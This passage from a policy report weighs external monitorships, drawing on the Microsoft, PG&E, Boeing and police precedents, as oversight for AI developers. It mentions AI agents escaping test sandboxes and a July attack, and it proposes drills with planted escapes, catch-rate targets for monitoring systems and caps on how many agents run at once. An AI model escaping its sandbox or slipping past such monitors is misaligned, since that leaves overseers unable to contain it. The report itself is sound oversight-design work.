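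An agreement between OpenAI and Anthropic to delay new models until both had monitors could face the same objection. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants developers to cooperate voluntarily under a legal waiver from the American government. The waiver would need clear limits, or companies could use a safety agreement to keep prices high or shut out smaller rivals.

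Cooperation short of a joint slowdown carries less antitrust risk. Developers can usually share warnings about security flaws or develop common tests, as long as they do not use the meetings to coordinate prices or release dates. They can also lobby together for a law that binds them all. Separate court orders or regulatory requirements avoid most of the risk because the companies have not made an agreement. If several developers used the same monitor, each order would have to bar it from sharing one developer's plans with another.

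### Developers abroad and open-weight models

An American monitorship would not cover most foreign developers, which raises the objection that they could catch up while an American company is held back. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. A 30-day hold at one American company would equal about a seventh of the average gap, and other American companies would still be ahead. The objection is much stronger against a six-month pause across the whole American industry, which could close most of the gap.

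Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. Yeni Safak, citing Epoch, says that such models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The software platform Vercel reported that open-weight models handled more than half of its text traffic in August, up from 13 per cent in April. A monitor could check a developer's tests before the developer released the weights, but could do nothing about copies already downloaded. A user might then run hundreds of agents with no developer watching.

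This limits what monitoring can achieve, but monitoring the leading companies is still useful because they build the most capable models first and run them in large numbers inside their own networks. Finding a dangerous behaviour there could give others several months to prepare before open-weight models caught up. The warning would have to reach the public in time, so the monitor would need permission to describe the danger without revealing how the model worked.

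### Whether monitoring can help the company

Developers may recover some of the costs of monitoring if it makes others trust them more. Customers might prefer a company whose repairs an outsider has tested, and insurers might charge it less. Investors might value it more highly if they worried less about an expensive failure.

Anthropic warned in its prospectus that failing to manage safety risks could damage its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also warned that a serious incident involving "any frontier AI" could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt its business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic therefore has a financial interest in its rivals' safety as well as its own, which is an argument for monitoring all of these companies.

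In its prospectus, Anthropic warned that its precautions could make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, according to Yeni Safak. *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*, an Indian Express article about an earlier draft, says Anthropic considered constant releases necessary to stay competitive and called the returns on its safety spending unclear. Safety research also competed with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

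Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so these warnings are weak evidence of what managers expect. Jay Ritter, a finance professor, told CBS News in *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks. The warnings do identify ways safety could raise or lower profits.

Evidence from buyers and investors is no clearer. Anthropic received nearly two-thirds of spending on Vercel's platform, although open-weight models handled most of the text. Customers evidently weren't choosing Anthropic for a low price, but better performance would explain that as well as safety would. Sam Altman said in September that safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment to go public", according to Hindustan Times, but Anthropic went ahead with its own filing. Its estimated value had fallen from $2 trillion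 in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion, but Yeni Safak attributes investors' caution to slower growth and falling prices.

The benefit to insurers is plausible but untested. To cover losses from escaped agents, an insurer would need to know how often agents escape and how quickly staff respond. A monitor's drills and alert records could supply some of that information, and the insurer could offer a lower premium if the results were good. A company would gain little from a monitor whose findings stayed sealed, because the insurer would have only the company's own account.

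## What earlier monitorships achieved

The costs of a monitor are easier to measure than the benefits. Companies with monitors have usually done something worse than companies without them, so a simple comparison of their later conduct could make monitors look harmful. Disasters are also rare. A company with a 5 per cent chance of a disaster each year has a 77 per cent chance of avoiding one for five years, even if its monitor does nothing.

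Secrecy makes the problem worse. Daily Journal's *The Secret Life of Corporate Monitors* quotes a complaint that monitors' work is "entirely a black box" because no part of their reports is public.

### What the Justice Department knew about its own agreements

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined 152 agreements in which prosecutors had deferred or dropped charges against companies. Some of the agreements required monitors. GAO's report, *Corporate Crime* (2009), found that the Justice Department had no measure of whether the agreements reformed the companies.

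One of the two measures that officials, companies and monitors suggested was whether the company offended again. To use it, the department would have to decide whether bribery counted as a repeat of, say, commodities fraud, and whether one employee's crime counted against the whole company. Officials also said they lacked the resources to watch companies after their agreements ended.

The other measure was whether the company had met the agreement's terms. GAO knew of only one company that prosecutors had charged for breaking its agreement and two whose agreements they had extended. A senior official took the small number of violations as a sign that the agreements worked, but it could also mean that prosecutors were easily satisfied.

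The department chose the second measure, and from December 2010 it counted how many agreements ended successfully and unsuccessfully each year. GAO considered its recommendation fulfilled. These counts are weak evidence of reform, because a company can do everything it promised and still have the original problem, as Facebook's early privacy assessments showed.

### Whether companies with monitors break fewer laws

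The best statistical evidence on company monitors comes from Gallo, Lynch and Tomy (2023). *Out of Site, Out of Mind?* covers 193 deferred and non-prosecution agreements with publicly listed companies from 2001 to 2019, 59 of which required a monitor. It compares the change in violations at companies with monitors to the change at companies that had similar agreements but no monitor. Violations included accounting, environmental, employment and bribery offences.

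Companies committed 18 to 25 per cent fewer violations while a monitor was in place. After the monitor left, violations returned to their earlier level.

Gallo and colleagues translate the reduction into 8 to 12 fewer violations per company, which seems too high. They appear to have applied the percentages to the average company's total of 46 violations from 2000 to 2019, but the reduction lasted only as long as the monitor stayed, and the average agreement lasted 30 months. If violations were spread evenly over the 20 years, a company would have had about six in that time, and the monitor would have prevented one or two at most.

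The percentages themselves are more convincing. The two groups had similar records before their agreements, and the result held when Gallo and colleagues matched companies on the penalty, the board's independence and the wording of the agreement. They also found that environmental inspections did not fall while monitors were present, which is evidence, at least for environmental offences, that regulators did not go easier on companies that already had a monitor. Prosecutors may still have known things about the companies that no database records.

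To find out how monitors reduced violations, the study measured how executives talked about ethics and compliance when answering questions on investor calls. Their answers improved while the monitor was there, but the improvement then faded, as did the fall in violations. These answers are a poor measure of a company's culture because executives can learn what to say. The improvement lasted longer when the monitor had done similar work before or stayed longer, which favours experienced monitors and long terms.

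Monitors cost companies about 2 per cent of net income. The companies also became less innovative, judging by their patents, and this effect continued after the monitor left. Patents are a poor measure of innovation at AI developers, which keep many of their methods secret. But a developer that became more cautious might cut experimental safety research as well as risky training runs, so a monitor should check what the company has stopped doing.

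*Soft on Corporate Crime*, by the American advocacy group Public Citizen, argues that deferred and non-prosecution agreements do not stop companies from reoffending. Gallo and colleagues cannot settle that question, because every company they studied had such an agreement. Their study shows only that adding a monitor seems to help for a while.

### Microsoft's technical committee

Microsoft's technical committee is the closest precedent for a monitor inside an AI developer. In 2001 an appeals court upheld the government's core claim that Microsoft had illegally protected its Windows monopoly, partly by using contracts to stop computer makers from supporting rival software. A November 2002 consent decree banned those practices. It also required Microsoft to license its communications protocols, the rules Windows computers use to exchange data with Microsoft's servers, so that competitors could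 build servers that worked with Windows.

The Justice Department's *Third Revised Proposed Final Judgment* set out the committee's terms. The plaintiffs chose one member, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. All had to be experts in software design and programming. Unless both sides agreed otherwise, members could not have worked for Microsoft or a competitor in the past year, and could not work for either for two years after serving. The rule still allowed people who knew the company, and Datamation's *Stritter Completes Microsoft Overview Committee* identifies one nominee, Franklin Fite, as a former Microsoft executive.

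The committee had a permanent office at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. Members could read the source code, use any system that employees could use and interview anyone at the company. Microsoft paid for the committee and its staff, and had to cover members' legal liabilities unless they had acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. A similar clause could protect an AI monitor appointed under a settlement.

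The committee reported to the plaintiffs every six months and had to notify them immediately if it suspected a violation. It could not order Microsoft to do anything. The plaintiffs could not use its findings as evidence in an enforcement proceeding or call its members to testify, so they would have had to prove any violation from other evidence. An order for OpenAI should not copy this restriction, because few people outside the company could repeat a monitor's work.

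The committee spent much of its effort on the protocol documentation, which it tested partly by trying to build software from it. According to the Justice Department's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2006), the committee checked Microsoft's first fixes for 58 serious problems and found that only five of the problems were fully solved. Microsoft then assigned more senior engineers and tightened its quality controls, and about 66 per cent of a later group of 37 fixes appeared to work. If the plaintiffs had taken Microsoft's word, they would have counted all 58 problems as solved. Nobody outside OpenAI has checked its summer patches in this way.

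Microsoft eventually concluded that fixing the documents one problem at a time would not work, and agreed to rewrite much of them. The plaintiffs wanted a court order to keep Robert Muglia, a senior vice-president, in charge until the work was finished and to make him available to answer the judge's questions. Microsoft also stopped charging licensees royalties until the documents were substantially complete, which gave it a financial reason to finish them.

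The decree was due to expire in 2007, but Microsoft agreed to extend the part on protocols. The Justice Department had the committee members' terms extended to match, so the people who knew the code could stay. The committee also tested pre-release versions of Windows Vista. According to the Justice Department, the committee shared a fault-tracking system with Microsoft so that Vista would not ship with known problems.

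The Justice Department's *Joint Status Report on Microsoft's Compliance with the Final Judgments* (2011) reports 6,018 active problems at the end of 2010, after the committee found far more in December than anyone had expected. By late April 2011 the two sides had resolved nearly all of them. More than 400 Microsoft employees and contract staff were working on the documentation. The decree expired on 12 May 2011, after eight and a half years.

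The committee completed its narrow task, since the plaintiffs judged the documents complete enough for competitors to use. It is less clear whether the decree restored competition. In *Microsoft Antitrust Final Judgment Expires May 12* (2011), the Justice Department called the committee's members and staff "invaluable" and said nearly every market for the kinds of software at issue had become more competitive. But the department was judging its own remedy, and the rise of mobile devices would have weakened Microsoft anyway. According to the law firm Wells Drew, Bert Foer, president of the American Antitrust Institute, called the remedy "a slap on the wrist" and noted that Windows still had around 90 per cent of the personal computer market.

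### PG&E's probation

The monitor at the California utility PG&E worked under a judge with much stronger powers, but the results were worse. In September 2010 a PG&E gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno, near San Francisco, killing eight people and destroying 38 homes. A jury convicted the company in 2016 of breaking pipeline safety law and obstructing the federal investigation. In January 2017 Judge Thelton Henderson fined it $3 million and put it on probation for five years with an outside monitor.

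Mark Filip, a former deputy attorney general, led the monitor's team. His mandate covered the safety of PG&E's gas pipelines and its electricity network, which soon proved more dangerous. In November 2018 a worn part on an old transmission line started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E later pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter.

William Alsup, who had taken over the case from Henderson, responded in January 2019 by proposing that PG&E inspect its whole grid and, in high winds, use only the lines it had found to be safe. The company said this could cost up to $150 billion. In April, Alsup instead ordered PG&E to obey the existing rules on clearing trees near power lines, barred it from paying dividends until it did, and had the monitor make unannounced inspections. The monitor's inspectors found trees that PG&E's contractors had missed.

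The fires continued, and in 2021 a tree touching a PG&E line started the Dixie Fire, which burned more than 960,000 acres. When probation ended in January 2022, Alsup called PG&E "a continuing menace to California" and wrote that the company had set at least 31 wildfires during the five years and that 113 people had died.

These deaths do not prove that the monitor was useless. PG&E had neglected maintenance for decades, a long drought had dried out the forests, and some of the fires started within months of the monitor's arrival. There was also no second explosion like the one in San Bruno, although such explosions are rare. The inspections gave Judge Alsup evidence he would not have got from PG&E. But PG&E still had to remove the dangerous trees they identified, and it had far more trees than its crews could clear quickly. Alsup also could not stop the company from operating, because millions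 of people needed electricity.

When PG&E's probation ended, California's utility regulator brought in its own safety monitor, Filsinger Energy Partners, for five years. Filsinger specialises in energy, while Filip's law firm had to hire technical help. Filsinger reports to the regulator and cannot give PG&E orders. Over the next three years, investigators did not blame PG&E's equipment for any fire as large as Dixie. The monitor may have had little to do with this, because PG&E had started using settings in 2021 that cut the power within a tenth of a second when something touches a line.

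### Boeing's agreements and the production cap

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down. Prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator, about that software. Under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement in January 2021, Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion, most of it to airlines. Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor because they judged that the misconduct was not widespread and that senior managers had not taken part. Boeing reported on its own progress instead.

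On 5 January 2024, two days before the 2021 agreement was due to end, a panel called a door plug blew off a 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that four bolts meant to hold the panel in place were missing when the aircraft left the factory. In May prosecutors told the court that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an effective compliance programme.

A monitor appointed under the 2021 agreement might have noticed sooner that the compliance programme was weak, but probably would not have prevented the accident. The agreement concerned fraud, so the monitor would probably have reviewed what employees told regulators, not whether mechanics had put the bolts back.

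In July 2024, Boeing agreed to plead guilty and accept a monitor for three years. Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December. He objected to a diversity policy that would have applied to the monitor's selection, and to the court's small role in choosing and supervising the monitor. The deal also prevented him from making Boeing follow the monitor's recommendations as a condition of probation.

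After the judge objected, Boeing got a compliance consultant rather than a stronger monitor. In May 2025 prosecutors and Boeing agreed that the company would avoid prosecution, pay or invest about $1.1 billion, and hire the consultant, who would report to the department. O'Connor doubted that a consultant chosen by Boeing would make flying safer, but he dismissed the case in November 2025 because he thought he had no power to refuse. If California and OpenAI negotiate a settlement, they should ask early what role the judge expects to play.

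The FAA acted much faster than the prosecutors. It grounded about 170 similar aircraft the day after the door plug came off and sent more inspectors into the factories. Less than three weeks after the accident, it capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. The FAA raised the cap to 42 in October 2025 after reviewing Boeing's safety and production.

The production cap gave Boeing a commercial reason to improve, and the FAA could impose it without winning a lawsuit. Its effect is hard to isolate, since Boeing made fewer than 38 planes a month for much of 2024, partly because it chose to slow production and partly because of a seven-week strike. But the cap stopped managers from rushing to make up the lost output.

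### Court-supervised police reform

Research on American police reform shows that supervision can change behaviour in unwanted ways. The Justice Department can investigate a police force for a pattern of unlawful conduct, and many investigations lead to a consent decree overseen by a monitor.

Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer, in *Policing the Police* (2020), compared crime in cities whose police were under investigation with crime in similar cities. On average, homicides and total crime fell slightly after investigations, except in Baltimore, Chicago, Cincinnati, Riverside and Ferguson, where the investigation followed a widely publicised incident of police violence. Devi and Fryer estimated that those five investigations led to almost 900 extra homicides and 34,000 extra serious crimes over two years.

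Their preferred explanation is that officers did less. In Chicago, contacts between police and civilians fell by almost 90 per cent in the month after the announcement. But with only five such cities, it is hard to separate the effect of the investigation from that of public anger over the incident.

Li Sian Goh's *Going Local* (2020) reached a more favourable result by comparing changes in police killings at departments under federal intervention with changes elsewhere. Consent decrees with court-appointed monitors were associated with about 29 per cent fewer killings, while interventions without that supervision showed no clear benefit. An earlier study by Zachary Powell, Michele Bisaccia Meitl and John Worrall (2017) covered 23 places with consent decrees and found a modest fall in civil rights lawsuits against the police.

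These results can all be true. Goh measured the conduct the decrees were meant to change, while Devi and Fryer measured a side effect of the investigations that preceded them. Officers who stop fewer people may kill fewer people and also deter less crime.

Similarly, an AI developer that feared punishment for every escape could reduce its escapes by running fewer tests. A monitor should therefore track how much testing the company does, and treat a sharp fall as a possible problem.

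### Which features would work for AI

| Arrangement | Who could enforce changes | Technical staff | Could anyone halt work? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's committee, 2002–2011 | A federal judge, at the plaintiffs' request | Three software experts and their staff | The committee could not | Usable documentation after long delays |
| PG&E's probation, 2017–2022 | A federal judge | Lawyers with hired inspectors | The judge, at the risk of blackouts | No second San Bruno, but many deadly fires |
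| PG&E's state monitor, since 2022 | The state regulator | Energy specialists | The monitor could not | Too many other changes to tell |
| Boeing's 2021 agreement | Prosecutors | None from outside | No | Prosecutors found a breach |
| Boeing's production cap, from 2024 | The FAA | Inspectors in the factories | Yes, and the FAA did | Higher output only after official review |
| Police consent decrees | A federal judge | Often lawyers and former police chiefs | Not in practice | Fewer killings in one study |

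These cases are useful for showing how each feature worked, but they are too few and too different to show which mattered most. PG&E, for instance, had a determined judge but also a much more dangerous problem than Microsoft's.

The use of resident technical experts would transfer well to AI developers. Microsoft's committee could test the product itself and reject a fix that did not work. Daily Journal describes a more traditional monitor, Dan Ray, who toured overseas plants with up to four accountants and lawyers to look for signs that a company's attitude had changed. Such visits could show whether sales staff had heard about a bribery rule, but not whether an AI agent could escape its sandbox.

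Putting a named executive in charge of repairs would also carry over to AI developers. At OpenAI, it could help stop warnings from getting lost between teams. A judge could require one senior engineer to answer for all the repairs and explain delays in court, as Muglia did.

Halting work should be easier at an AI developer than at PG&E, because pausing training or testing does not cut off anyone's electricity. A judge or regulator could also copy the FAA and limit the scale of the work. For example, OpenAI might be allowed to run no more than 50 agents at once in cyber tests until it had passed a series of unannounced drills, then 200, then as many as it liked. Such a limit would have made the July attack much smaller.

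An AI developer's monitor would have to work faster than the committee did under Microsoft's decree. The committee had years to test Vista before its release, whereas leading AI developers now release new models every few months. By the time a monitor had checked 58 fixes by hand, the company might have replaced the model they were for. The monitor would need automated tests that it could rerun on each new model and each new version of the sandbox.

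The lack of settled safety standards is a harder problem. Boeing's design called for four bolts, and California law requires at least four feet between branches and many power lines in wildland areas. An inspector can check both with little dispute. No comparable rule specifies how often agents may escape in testing, or what share of escapes a monitoring system must catch. Without a standard, a monitor would have to rely on the company's own promises, as Facebook's first assessor did.

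A court order can set provisional standards for one company. It might require OpenAI's monitoring system to catch at least 95 of 100 planted escapes, and staff to pause the work within 30 minutes in every drill. The numbers would be partly arbitrary, so the judge should review them every six months. The external monitor should also change the planted cases each time.

Repeated drills would be a better way to judge an AI monitor than counting incidents. Gallo and colleagues could count violations because regulators had recorded them in much the same way for years. At an AI developer, the count would probably rise in a good monitor's first year because someone was looking harder. The monitor should run its drills in the first weeks, before the company has changed much, and repeat them at the end. Someone should run them again a year after the monitor leaves, because the improvement at other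 companies had disappeared by then.
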